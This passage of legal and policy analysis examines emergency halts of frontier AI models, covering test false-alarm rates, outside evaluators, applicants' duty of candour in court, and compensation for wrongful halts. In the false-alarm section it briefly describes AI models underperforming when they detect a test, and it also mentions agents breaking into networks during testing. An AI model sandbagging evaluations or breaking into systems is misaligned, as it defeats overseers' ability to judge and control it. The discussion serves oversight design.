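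The FRONTIER Act excludes information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival chatbot gives them too. But weapons help counts only if it is "not publicly available", and the developer would argue that help from a rival's public model is publicly available. Halting one model may also prevent almost nothing, because its users can move to another. The sensible next step is to test the rivals' models too, since a danger should not be ignored just because several models share it.

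### The false-alarm problem

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe models. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15 percent, are dangerous.

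The share of flagged models that are dangerous depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If 1 model in 10 is dangerous, 67 percent of flagged models are dangerous, but if 1 in 1,000 is, fewer than 2 percent are. Officials would seldom pick models to test at random, though. Danger is more common among models that have already broken into someone's computer, so a flag against one of them is more likely to be correct.

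A statute that required danger to be more likely than not would forbid a halt when the chance of danger was 15 percent. Yet in the earlier example of an AI agent with a suspected payment-system flaw, that chance justified the first three days of a halt, but not the next eleven.

Those three days are most valuable if someone uses them to run a second test. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent. Among the 585 flagged models, it flags 81 of the dangerous ones and about 25 of the safe ones. A model that fails both tests therefore has a 77 percent chance of being dangerous, which makes the longer halt easy to justify. A model that passes the second test has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and the official should end its halt. The drawback is that the second test wrongly clears 9 of the 90 dangerous models that the first one caught.

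A second test adds much less if it has the same errors as the first. Suppose both use similar questions, and half of the safe models that failed the first test also fail the second. A model that fails both then has only about a 25 percent chance of being dangerous. A different team using a different method confirms a result much better than the same team repeating the same test.

An official who wants to find a problem can also keep testing until one turns up. If a safe model takes twenty independent tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. The FRONTIER Act limits this somewhat. Before making the finding that a final order requires, the department must apply any testing methods the Secretary has published that bear on the danger. If the Secretary has published no such methods, this limit has no effect. Developers could help by announcing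 which results would make them withdraw a model, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one provider for promising to pause "when necessary" without saying precisely what would trigger a pause.

Frequent false alarms also make people slow to react to a real one. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators saw high-pressure alarms and blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. Perez notes that the cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

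AI models can also defeat a test by underperforming when they detect it. This is worse than ordinary error because the models most able to do it may be the most dangerous. If this cut the share of dangerous models that the test catches from 90 to 30 percent, 70 of every 100 dangerous models would pass, so a pass would give an official little evidence that a model is safe. Only 6 percent of the flagged models would be dangerous.

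### Whose evidence counts

The developer holds most of the evidence about a model, including the logs, the internal test results and the model itself, but outsiders sometimes see the harm first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If a halt had depended on the developer's report, it could not have been ordered during those four days.

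A developer's report that its product is dangerous deserves more weight than its assurance that the product is safe. A company that reports a danger in its own product is acting against its interests, so officials have good reason to believe it. Its assurance of safety still deserves some weight, because nobody else may know the system as well. But if officials respond to every report of danger with a halt, companies will stop reporting dangers or stop looking for them.

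Both main frontier bills therefore bring in outside evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators need a government licence and must show that they are independent of the AI industry. If they find an imminent catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The government can also order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the false-alarm figures show why such confirmation is needed. But these evaluators cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The emergency power also covers smaller frontier developers, for which the government might have no outside assessment to rely on.

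Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an evaluator would still want the lab to hire it again the next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

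The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order and make its own detailed argument, since an evaluator's warning would not be enough to win the case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case, but lawyers would argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

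Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof as a guard against abuse, but accepted that it must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He compared the draft to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that in workplace cases the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He also pointed out that the government's only source of information from inside the lab may be the evaluator the lab picked. If so, Commerce would have to build the independent case the draft requires without its own access to the lab.

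The FRONTIER Act allows for urgency by requiring proof in stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment. The department must then show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. Federal contracting rules also use "adequate evidence" as the standard for suspending a contractor, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is well short of proof that a catastrophe is likely, which seems right for a temporary order but would be a weak basis for keeping a model off the market for months.

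Independence is of limited use without access. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score for how thoroughly people have tested a model:

**Score = hours of testing × independence × access, added up over all evaluators**

The weights for independence and access each have a maximum of 1. Mehta's provisional access weights run from 1 for someone who can examine the model's internals to 0.2 for someone who can only send it questions. Suppose a developer's own staff spend 400 hours with full access, and we give them an independence weight of 0.25. They add 100 points. A fully independent team that can only ask questions adds 80 points in 400 hours. The weights are guesses, and the score measures only how thoroughly people have examined a model, so a model with a high score can still be dangerous. But the formula shows a real flaw in laws that require an outside evaluator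 without saying what the evaluator may see.

### The drilling moratorium

*Hornbeck v. Salazar* (2010), the lawsuit over the deepwater drilling moratorium, is the best-known American example of a court rejecting an emergency halt for lack of evidence. The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers on 20 April 2010, and the Interior Department imposed the moratorium on 28 May. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supply offshore rigs, sued along with other businesses.

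Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction on 22 June. In a passage Perez quotes, he called the order a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had no evidence about the other rigs individually. The department's safety report had also implied that the outside engineers who reviewed it supported the moratorium, which several of them publicly denied.

The department withdrew the order and issued a new one on 12 July. The new order identified the affected rigs by their equipment instead of the depth of the water, and gave more evidence, but it stopped much the same drilling. An appeal court then dismissed the dispute over the first moratorium as moot, since that order no longer existed. Feldman held the department in contempt for defying his injunction and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees. The Fifth Circuit reversed him, holding that the injunction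 did not forbid the department to impose a second moratorium.

The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. No appeal court decided whether the evidence for the first moratorium was good enough, and Feldman ruled only on a preliminary injunction. The case also did not establish that officials must prove each machine dangerous before stopping it. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence from two crashes. Those aircraft shared a design, so a fault in one was good evidence about the rest. The rigs, however, differed in equipment, crews and wells, so the department had to explain why those differences did not matter.

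The injunction did not save the drilling industry from the halt either. Deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, according to an estimate that Perez cites, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The demand for better evidence led the Interior Department to write a better order, but it could not stop officials who were determined to impose a halt. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts were "materially different". The department would have said that its new evidence met that test, so a court would still have had to compare the two orders.

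Copies of one AI model are much more like the 737 MAX than like the rigs, because they share the same learned parameters. A flaw in one copy is usually a flaw in all of them, but their safeguards can differ. The two Anthropic models in the June dispute were the same model underneath, but the public version had filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model, while selected cybersecurity teams used a version with some safeguards removed. Evidence that the cybersecurity teams' version can write attack software would not show that users could get the public version to do so. An official who wanted to halt the public version would need evidence that its filters fail, and one who wanted to halt every company's models would need evidence about each model.

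## The applicant's duty of candour

A regulator with evidence against a model may want a judge to halt it before the developer can respond. Judges will hear a without-notice application if the danger cannot wait for a full hearing, or if a warning would defeat the purpose of the order. A developer that learned of the request might, for example, copy the model to servers abroad. But a judge who hears only the regulator cannot tell what the regulator has left out.

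A single omission can change the outcome. In the earlier false-alarm example, a model that failed one test had about a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, but that chance fell to about 2 percent if the model passed a second test. A regulator that reports the failure but not the pass says nothing false, yet it makes the danger look roughly eight times as likely as it is.

Courts therefore require the applicant to disclose facts that weaken its own case. In *Thomas A. Edison Ltd. v. Bullock* (1912), the High Court of Australia held that the applicant must present the facts that the absent party would probably have used in its defence.

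### The English rule

The Court of Appeal's *The King v. The General Commissioners* (1917), which lawyers usually call *ex parte Princess de Polignac*, arose from a tax assessment. The princess was an American who had married a Frenchman, and she owed British tax on her foreign income only if she was resident in Britain. In the tax commissioners' absence, she obtained a provisional order requiring them to justify the assessment. She swore that she had only visited Britain, sometimes staying at her brother's house in Chelsea. She did not mention that she had paid £4,000 for the house and its furniture, that she paid the servants, or that her brother was the buyer because she feared that owning a house would make her taxable.

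Her lawyers argued that the house legally belonged to her brother and that she had therefore told the truth. The judges cancelled the order anyway, without deciding whether she owed the tax, and accepted that she might never be able to apply again. Lord Justice Scrutton reasoned that a court is supposed to know the law but knows nothing about the facts until the applicant supplies them.

The Court of Appeal's *Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe and Others* (1988) set out the modern rules. Robbers had stolen about £25 million in gold and other valuables from the company at Heathrow. The company traced some of the money to a property deal in London's docklands and obtained a without-notice order freezing the proceeds. It did not tell the judge that one defendant, Stephen Kay, had spoken openly to its loss adjusters about his friend, a solicitor who had run companies on money from the robbery. Kay's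 openness suggested he might not have known where the money came from.

A fact is material if the judge needs to know it to deal with the request. The court decides whether a fact is material, regardless of what the applicant thought. The applicant is also responsible for facts it would have discovered by making proper inquiries. How extensive those inquiries must be depends on the kind of case, the likely effect of the order on the defendant, and the time available. A regulator that wants to switch off a model used in hospitals would therefore have to inquire more thoroughly than one that wants to suspend a single feature, but a regulator with only two hours would not have to repeat a month of testing.

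An applicant that breaks the duty normally loses the order and may have to pay the other side's legal costs. This takes away an advantage it should not have had and warns future applicants. The judge can still keep the order or grant a new one, but Lord Justice Balcombe said that judges should use this discretion sparingly. An innocent mistake counts in the applicant's favour but does not guarantee that the order survives. In *Brink's Mat* the omission was material but innocent, and the court kept the order because the first judge would have made it at once even if he had known the omitted facts.

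*Full and frank disclosure*, a note by the law firm RPC on a blackmail case, reports a ruling that applicants must draw attention to the most important weaknesses in their evidence or law. The ruling goes further than Scrutton, who limited the duty to facts. A regulator could not meet this duty by mentioning only on page 600 of an annex that the AI system had passed a safety test.

Public authorities owe the same duty. The Privy Council confirmed this in *Attorney General v Jonathan Reid and 3 others (Bahamas)* (2024). It also repeated an English judge's advice that a prosecutor should "put on his defence hat", which means asking what the defendant's lawyer would say and then telling the judge.

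### The narrower American rules

Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs temporary restraining orders, the usual American form of without-notice relief. The applicant must give specific facts, in a sworn statement or a verified complaint, showing that irreparable harm will occur before the other side can respond. Its lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to notify the other side and the reasons for proceeding without notice. The certificate need not mention evidence against the order.

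The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d) fills much of this gap. It requires a lawyer in an ex parte proceeding to tell the judge all the material facts the lawyer knows, including unfavourable ones. States adopt their own versions and can discipline lawyers who break them. But the rule binds the lawyer rather than the client, and covers only what the lawyer knows. If an agency's engineers find that a model passed a test and don't tell the agency's lawyer, the lawyer can obey the rule and still give the judge a misleading picture.

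### The Carter Page applications

Something very similar happened when the FBI wanted to spy on Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national-security surveillance in the United States and normally hears only the government, approved four applications against Page between October 2016 and June 2017. The Justice Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the department, reported 7 significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last (Horowitz, 2019, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*).

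The FBI relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017, Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on those reports. The agents did not pass this information to the department's lawyers, so the three later applications left it out. All four applications omitted that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with certain Russian intelligence officers, and one of those dealings overlapped with the FBI's case against him.

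Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had misled anyone on purpose, but they gave him no satisfactory explanation either. An FBI lawyer, however, had apparently meant to mislead the agent swearing to the last application, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019). The court held that FBI staff who mislead the department's lawyers equally mislead the court. For surveillance cases, this closes the gap that the Model Rule leaves between lawyer and client. The department later conceded that at least the last two applications had not justified the surveillance, according to the court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020).

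The FBI already had a safeguard against this. Since 2001, its "Woods Procedures" had required agents to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 other applications and found breaches of the procedures in all of them. The DOJ then reported 209 errors to the court and considered 4 material. At least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020 had a missing, destroyed or incomplete file.

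The Page applications may have been unusually bad, since the department judged only about 2 percent of the errors in the sample to be material. But the department was judging its own mistakes, and the auditors gave no opinion on how serious the errors were. The procedures also test only whether the file supports what an application includes, so they can fail to reveal that the agents left out the best evidence for the other side.

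Horowitz therefore recommended that agents give the department's lawyers any information that undermines their case, and recheck old claims each time they seek a renewal. The FBI revised its policies in July 2021. Congress amended the surveillance law extensively in April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. *56 Key Reforms*, a summary of the House bill on the Celeste for Utah campaign website, lists a duty to disclose potentially exculpatory information. It also lists discipline, up to dismissal, for intentional misconduct.

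### The Tchenguiz warrants

Britain's Serious Fraud Office failed in a similar way in March 2011, when it obtained warrants to search the homes and offices of the businessmen Robert and Vincent Tchenguiz in an investigation connected with the Icelandic bank Kaupthing. The High Court declared the warrants unlawful in *Rawlinson & Hunter Trustees SA and others v Central Criminal Court* (2012). The office had described some transactions wrongly, never explained how the relevant markets worked, and left out points against the searches. The judge who issued the warrants would have refused those for Robert's premises if he had known the truth, and the office conceded that those for Vincent's could not stand.

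The office argued that it could have made a proper case against Robert. The High Court thought this was possible but would not let the office repair its application after the searches. The judges also criticised the office for relying on Grant Thornton, an accounting firm that owed duties to its own clients, when it had too few expert staff to check what the firm told it. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a tip from a rival developer.

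The former director had defended himself by pointing out that the judge would have issued the warrants only if satisfied that they were right. In a later ruling on legal costs, *Rawlinson and Hunter Trustees SA & Ors v Central Criminal Court* (2012), the High Court answered that this made accurate disclosure even more important. It ordered the office to pay costs on a basis reserved for conduct well outside the norm.

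The Serious Fraud Office (2014) then agreed to pay Vincent and his businesses £3 million plus their reasonable costs, with £3 million due towards those costs within 21 days. A week later the Serious Fraud Office (2014) settled with Robert's side for £1.5 million plus costs. It apologised to both brothers. Tadeo (2014), in *Robert Tchenguiz gets £1.5 million in damages after botched SFO investigation*, put the total cost to taxpayers at £7.5 million. That is the sum of the three payments, so it probably leaves out Robert's costs and anything still owing on Vincent's.

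The ruling against the warrants also came late, nearly seventeen months after they were issued. An AI company might not survive a halt of that length, so the threat of losing in court later is a poor substitute for accurate disclosure at the start.

### When the evidence is secret

After a halt, a developer can usually read the evidence and look for omissions, unless the government keeps that evidence secret, as with the undisclosed basis for the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

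Britain deals with this problem through special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who read the secret evidence and argue for the party who cannot see it. Parliament introduced them for immigration cases in 1997 and later allowed them in other civil cases. After reading the evidence, an advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with that party. This would be a serious handicap in an AI case, because the developer's engineers might be the only people who know that an alleged attack no longer works. The court could reduce the problem by letting the advocate send the engineers technical questions that a judge has checked for secrets.

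American surveillance judges have advisers, called amici curiae, who assist the court and do not represent the target. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the surveillance courts must designate at least five people for this role and can appoint one whenever they think it appropriate. Most of the advisers' work concerns new legal questions. In a 2024 case described by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, the advisers and the government submitted briefs on two questions about searches of intercepted communications. A 2024 law also requires the court to designate lawyers to analyse the evidence and point out its weaknesses when the target is an American.

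An advocate or adviser cannot criticise a document the agency has left out of the file, so in an AI case either should be able to demand the agency's test logs and question the people who ran the tests. They would also need help from a technical expert with security clearance, since few lawyers could tell whether a log shows a real break-in or a harmless error message.

### A disclosure list for an AI halt

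No court has worked out what candour requires of a regulator that wants to halt an AI model. The table applies the English test by listing what the developer's lawyer would tell the judge.

| Subject | What the regulator should disclose |
|---|---|
| Contrary test results | Every relevant test it knows about, including passes, abandoned tests and the number of attempts |
| Rival models | Whether other available models can do the same thing, and whether anyone has tested them |
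| Fixes | What the developer has offered or installed, and why the regulator thinks it inadequate |
| Dependent services | Which hospitals, businesses and public bodies rely on the model, and what they would lose |
| The agency's own conflicts | Its contracts or disputes with the developer, pressure from ministers, and informants who would gain from a halt |
| Uncertainty | The range of its estimates, the assumptions behind them, and any disagreement among its staff |

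Suppose a regulator applies to halt a coding agent for 14 days because it "broke into a company network during testing". A candid regulator would disclose that the agent succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts, both before an update last Monday, and that nobody has tested the new version. It would add that a rival's agent succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts, and that the rival supplied the original tip. It would also disclose that the developer has offered to cut off the agent's network access, and that a hospital group uses the agent to maintain its appointment system.

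The judge might still order a halt, but would probably ask why cutting off network access was not enough and how soon the regulator could test the update. The regulator can dispute the points against it, for example by explaining that the developer's last two fixes failed within a day.

The duty should also continue while the halt is in force. The worst omissions in the Page case came in the renewal applications, after the FBI had learned that its main evidence was unreliable. A regulator that receives a reassuring test result on the third day of a halt should tell the judge without waiting for the next hearing.

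### Agencies that need no judge

An agency that can order a halt itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with the 737 MAX, does not need to apply to a judge first. English law imposes a similar duty of candour later, if somebody challenges the order. ICLR's *Uberrima fides*, a legal glossary entry, notes that the parties in judicial review must give full and accurate explanations of the relevant facts. By then the system may have been off for weeks. American courts usually review the agency's own record of its decision and presume that the record is complete, so the developer may find it hard to prove that officials ignored a contrary test result.

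A sworn public record could provide part of the scrutiny that a judge would. The official who signs the halt would swear to a statement covering the six subjects in the table, and publish it the same day. If some details would help attackers, the official would publish a shorter version and keep the full one for the reviewing court. Committing to its reasons at the outset would prevent the agency from inventing better ones later. Outside researchers and users could also point out mistakes within hours, which they cannot do after a closed hearing.

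The record would only partly replace the judge, because nobody independent would read it before the system was shut off. An oath also does little to prevent errors by people who don't know how to check the facts. FBI agents swore to the facts in the Page applications, and Horowitz found that some of those involved did not seem to know the basic requirements for checking them. The record would work best if a court had to examine it soon after the halt.

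### What the developer should disclose

A regulator should not lose an order for failing to disclose evidence that only the developer had. *Brink's Mat* supports this, because the Court of Appeal did not blame the company for leaving out the contents of certain police witness statements it had not seen when it applied. But if there is time to ask the developer for its test results, and alerting the developer would do no harm, the regulator's duty of inquiry should require it to ask.

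A developer that asks a judge to lift a halt overnight, without the regulator present, becomes an applicant and owes the full duty of candour. At an ordinary hearing the duty is much weaker. Each side's lawyers must not mislead the judge, but they can largely leave the other side to find the weaknesses in their case. This works badly when the developer holds most of the evidence.

Legislators could require any developer seeking a stay to disclose under oath what it knows about the alleged danger, including failed tests, incidents, staff warnings and evidence on whether its fix works. Like a halt triggered by test results, this requirement could discourage companies from testing. To reduce that risk, the duty should cover only the danger alleged in the order, and officials should not be able to fine a company merely for having found the problem. A developer with alarming test results could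 avoid disclosing them by not seeking a stay, but the halt would then remain in force, which is probably the right outcome.

### Omissions as a tactic

Candour rules let a developer contest an order over the applicant's omissions, even when the developer's model is dangerous. In *Brink's Mat*, Lord Justice Slade complained that defendants with little hope of winning on the merits had begun to seize on small omissions. He thought cancelling the order in that case would have been a punishment out of all proportion to the offence.

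The Bahamian case shows how much damage such an argument can do. Fraudsters had allegedly tricked Boeing into sending them about $2.3 million, and the attorney general of the Bahamas obtained an order freezing most of it. A judge later cancelled the order for other reasons, and the attorney general appealed. One sentence in the papers gave the closing date of the fraudsters' American bank account as January 2015, ten months before the account opened, instead of January 2016. In May 2021 the Bahamian Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal because the government had failed to point out the inconsistency, and the money was soon no longer frozen.

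The Privy Council reversed this decision in September 2024. It held that an applicant does not have to point out an obvious slip that gives the other side no real argument. The ruling is sensible, but it took more than three years, and a dangerous AI model could have run throughout that time. A judge who hears a complaint about candour should therefore normally leave the halt in place for the few days it takes to decide whether the omission matters.

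McKinney's *Material or misleading?* (2025) contrasts the date error with a case in which an applicant concealed a defence that the claim was too old. The AI equivalent would be a regulator failing to mention that the developer had already removed the dangerous feature. English judges seem to be getting stricter about such failures. *Full and frank disclosure*, a review of three 2025 cases by the law firm Farrer & Co, finds that judges are less tolerant of incomplete disclosure but still flexible about minor procedural errors.

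Judges are more forgiving when a public authority has breached the duty. They ask whether the public interest requires the order to stand now that the facts are known, but a sufficiently appalling failure can still lead them to cancel it. *Director of the Serious Fraud Office v A* (2007), a case note from the solicitors' association LCCSA, describes a judge who erred by cancelling an order without asking whether the omission was deliberate or relevant.

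This leniency protects the public from a dangerous system, but it weakens the deterrent, because a careless regulator can expect to keep its order. The judge can restore some of the deterrent without restarting the model, for example by making the agency pay the developer's costs, shortening the halt, and requiring a corrected statement from a more senior official. If the judge would have refused the halt on the full facts, as with the warrants against Robert Tchenguiz, the order should end unless new evidence justifies it.

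Candour need not slow the response to a real emergency much. The first judge in *Brink's Mat* made his order on 9 December 1986, after hearing the company's barrister but before the company had started its lawsuit or sworn any evidence. The company's solicitor swore a written account the next day. An AI regulator could likewise go through the six subjects with a judge by telephone and file the sworn version the next morning. It might have to admit that nobody has checked several of them yet.

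## Who pays for a wrongful halt

A regulator can disclose everything it knows and still halt a safe system. In the earlier example of an AI agent with a suspected payment-system flaw, a 14-day halt costs the developer $560 million. If the flaw turns out not to exist, somebody has to bear that loss. Courts usually make a private party who asks for a halt promise to cover the loss or put up money in advance. Public authorities seldom have to do either, although two British statutes require them to compensate businesses they wrongly stop.

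### Promises and bonds

In England, an applicant for an injunction gives an undertaking in damages, a promise to compensate the defendant if the injunction proves unjustified. In *The Financial Services Authority (a company limited by guarantee) v Sinaloa Gold*, a UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Mance (2013) traces the practice to the first half of the nineteenth century. Because the applicant makes the promise to the court, a judge decides whether to enforce it. If the injunction was unjustified, the judge will ordinarily order an inquiry into the defendant's losses, even if the applicant did nothing wrong, and will measure them much as if the applicant had broken a contract. The judge can refuse payment if the defendant's own conduct would make it unfair.

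The applicant's promise can also compensate people outside the dispute. In a 1981 case, a court froze cargo on a ship in the Welsh port of Barry and made the applicant promise to cover any income the port lost. The next year, the Court of Appeal refused to continue a similar order on any terms because it could have indefinitely trapped a ship owned by a company outside the dispute. A judge asked to halt an AI model could likewise require a promise to compensate the hospitals that use it, or refuse the halt because no promise would be enough.

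Rule 65(c) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone seeking a preliminary injunction to post security up front, in an amount the judge considers proper to cover the losses of a wrongly restrained party. That amount is normally the most the party can recover.

Posner (1983) applied this cap in *Coyne-Delany Co., Inc. v. Capital Development Board*, a dispute over replacing the plumbing at an Illinois prison. Coyne-Delany's flush valves kept failing, so the state board specified a rival's valves for the next phase. Coyne-Delany sued two days before the board was due to open the bids. The board asked for a $50,000 bond, but the judge set it at $5,000 because he expected his order to last only a week. A second judge then granted a preliminary injunction and refused to raise the bond. By the time an appeal court had reversed the second judge's decision and the board had sought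 new bids, the lowest bid had risen from $214,000 to $270,000.

The board claimed the $56,000 difference. Posner, who later wrote the injunction formula, held that it could recover no more than the $5,000 bond. He relied on the Supreme Court's remark in *W.R. Grace & Co. v. Local Union 759*, decided the same year, that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction has no claim for damages without a bond. He admitted that unlimited liability might help the legal system by discouraging injunction suits. But American litigants generally pay their own lawyers even when they win, and he thought it would be odd to spare the loser the winner's legal fees and then make it pay for every consequence of the injunction. With a cap, applicants also know how much they are risking and can drop the case if the bond is too high.

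Even the $5,000 was not guaranteed. Posner held that judges should normally order payment on a bond, and that an applicant's good faith alone is not enough reason to refuse it, but he sent the case back for the trial judge to weigh the other circumstances. He left open whether a defendant could recover more than the bond from an applicant that acted in bad faith.

Judges can also adjust a bond to what the applicant can afford. After a refinery in the Virgin Islands sprayed oil on nearby properties, residents won an order requiring the refinery's owners to supply bottled water. Judge Bibas of the Third Circuit upheld a $50,000 bond because it balanced the owners' costs against the residents' means. In *Habitat Education Center v. United States Forest Service*, an environmental group deposited $10,000 to stop a logging project, and that was the most the agency could recover from the group.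 Bray notes that judges often ignore the bond requirement altogether.

If the four nonprofits suing to freeze frontier development seek a preliminary injunction, California law will require them to promise to pay the defendants' losses up to an amount that the judge sets. The nonprofits could not pay anywhere near the cost of stopping new models at five of the largest AI developers, but an amount they could afford would give the companies almost no protection.

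Sometimes the defendant can offer security instead. Bray describes a "no-injunction bond", which the defendant posts to cover the applicant's losses if the judge refuses the injunction. The developer of the payment agent could offer to cover any thefts that the suspected flaw allowed, although it would need up to $10 billion. A bond would not justify leaving a medical chatbot running if its advice might kill people.

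### Strict liability in Germany

Under section 945 of Germany's civil procedure code, an applicant who enforces an interim order that was unjustified from the outset must compensate the other side, with no cap and no need for proof of fault. Good faith is no defence, according to the law site marken.legal, because the applicant is liable for the risk created by using an urgent procedure. *Damages for a Wrongly Granted Preliminary Injunction Under German Law* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2025) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice reaffirmed the rule in March 2025.

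The rule covers only court orders, not other forms of pressure. The same article describes an April 2025 Düsseldorf judgment about a patent owner whose warning letter had led a rival to delay a generic drug. The court held that the owner was liable only if it was at fault. On that reasoning, strict liability would not have helped OpenAI when it delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. A government could therefore avoid paying compensation by requesting a delay instead of ordering one, and a developer that expected compensation might insist on a formal order.

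The European Union lets its member states choose between fault and strict liability, at least for intellectual property. Its Enforcement Directive requires that courts be able to order "appropriate compensation" when an interim measure proves unfounded. In *Bayer v Richter* (2019), Bayer had obtained interim orders based on a patent later found invalid. The EU's Court of Justice allowed Hungary to deny the other side compensation if the judge could consider all the circumstances, including whether Bayer had abused the orders, according to IPPT's *CJEU about the concept of “appropriate compensation” in the Enforcement Directive* (2019). Comparative Patent Remedies (2019) called this interpretation "bizarre" because courts outside the United States commonly make a losing applicant pay more than its bond.

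The court then accepted the opposite approach in *Mylan v Gilead* (2024). Mylan sought about €2.4 million for losses from an interim order in Finland, where the applicant for such an order is strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, according to IPKat (2024). EPLAW's *Mylan AB v. Gilead Sciences Finland Oy* (2024) reproduces the ruling, which permits strict liability if the judge can adjust the award, for example because the defendant contributed to its own loss. Kaikkonen and Sucksdorff point out in *CJEU ruling confirms permissibility of strict liability in preliminary injunction proceedings* that the Advocate General, who advises the court, had taken a different view.

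### Proving the loss

An injured party with a full right to compensation can still recover nothing, because it has to prove what would have happened without the injunction. Australia's *Commonwealth v Sanofi* litigation is the standard example. In 2007 Sanofi won an injunction that kept Apotex from selling a generic version of its blood thinner clopidogrel, and gave the usual undertaking. The courts later found the patent invalid. The Australian government, which subsidises medicines, claimed about A$325 million, arguing that a generic on the subsidy list would have triggered a price cut.

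The trial judge rejected the claim in 2020 because the government had not proved that Apotex would have applied to join the list at the time the government alleged. The High Court of Australia dismissed the final appeal in December 2024, seventeen years after the injunction, so the government recovered nothing under Sanofi's promise.

Billing records would make some of an AI developer's losses easier to prove, because they would show how much customers spent each day before the halt and how many came back. But the developer would have to deduct the computing costs it saved and any sales that the halt only delayed. If it lost $60 million a day in revenue and saved $20 million a day in computing costs, its loss would be $40 million a day. Losses from a halted launch would be the hardest to prove, because the developer would have no sales records for the new model and its rivals might have released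 something better the same week.

### Why public authorities usually pay nothing

English law exempts most public authorities from the undertaking because of *Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State* (1975). Ministers had set maximum prices for the company's tranquillisers after a monopoly inquiry. The company said the price order was invalid and threatened to charge more, so the government asked for an injunction. The House of Lords held that the government did not have to promise compensation. In Lord Diplock's view, the government had a duty to enforce the law while the courts considered the challenge, and taxpayers would have to fund any payment.

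Lord Wilberforce dissented, largely because the government was also the customer. If the government's price order proved invalid, the National Health Service would still have bought the drugs cheaply throughout the case. The same concern would arise if a government halted an AI model while running a competing one, or while negotiating the price of its own contract with the developer.

In Sinaloa Gold, the Supreme Court extended the exemption to third parties' losses. In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, obtained an order freezing the assets of businesses it accused of selling shares illegally. The order mistakenly included a promise by the regulator to cover third parties' losses. Barclays, which held six of the frozen accounts, fought to keep the promise, but the court unanimously ruled against the bank.

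Mance reasoned that a private applicant chooses to sue for its own benefit and should back that choice with its own money. A regulator often has a duty to act and only a fixed budget, and fear of large claims might stop it from acting. English law also gives no general right to compensation for unlawful official decisions, and a victim can usually recover only if an official acted with malice or breached human rights. The regulator could already freeze an authorised firm's assets without going to court, and was exempt from damages if it did so wrongly. Mance thought it would be odd to make it liable when it took the more careful route of asking a judge.

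That last argument applies to AI. If an agency pays nothing when it orders a halt on its own authority, but has to promise $560 million when it asks a court for one, it will avoid the court whenever it can. A compensation rule should therefore cover both routes.

Judges had sometimes excused the government from giving an undertaking because its case looked strong, and Mance conceded to the critics that this was a poor reason. A promise to pay for a mistake costs very little if a mistake is very unlikely. Adrian Zuckerman, a law professor whom Mance cites, adds that the prospect of paying encourages officials to take more care.

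Despite the exemption, a judge can require an undertaking if the circumstances justify it. In 1999, a judge required one from the customs authorities when they tried to stop the sale of a business. The affected company has to describe the loss it fears and ask for the undertaking. Mance told judges to remember that without one, innocent people may suffer losses that nobody will compensate. A regulator can also end up paying for other kinds of misconduct, as the Serious Fraud Office did when it settled with the Tchenguiz brothers over its unlawful warrants.

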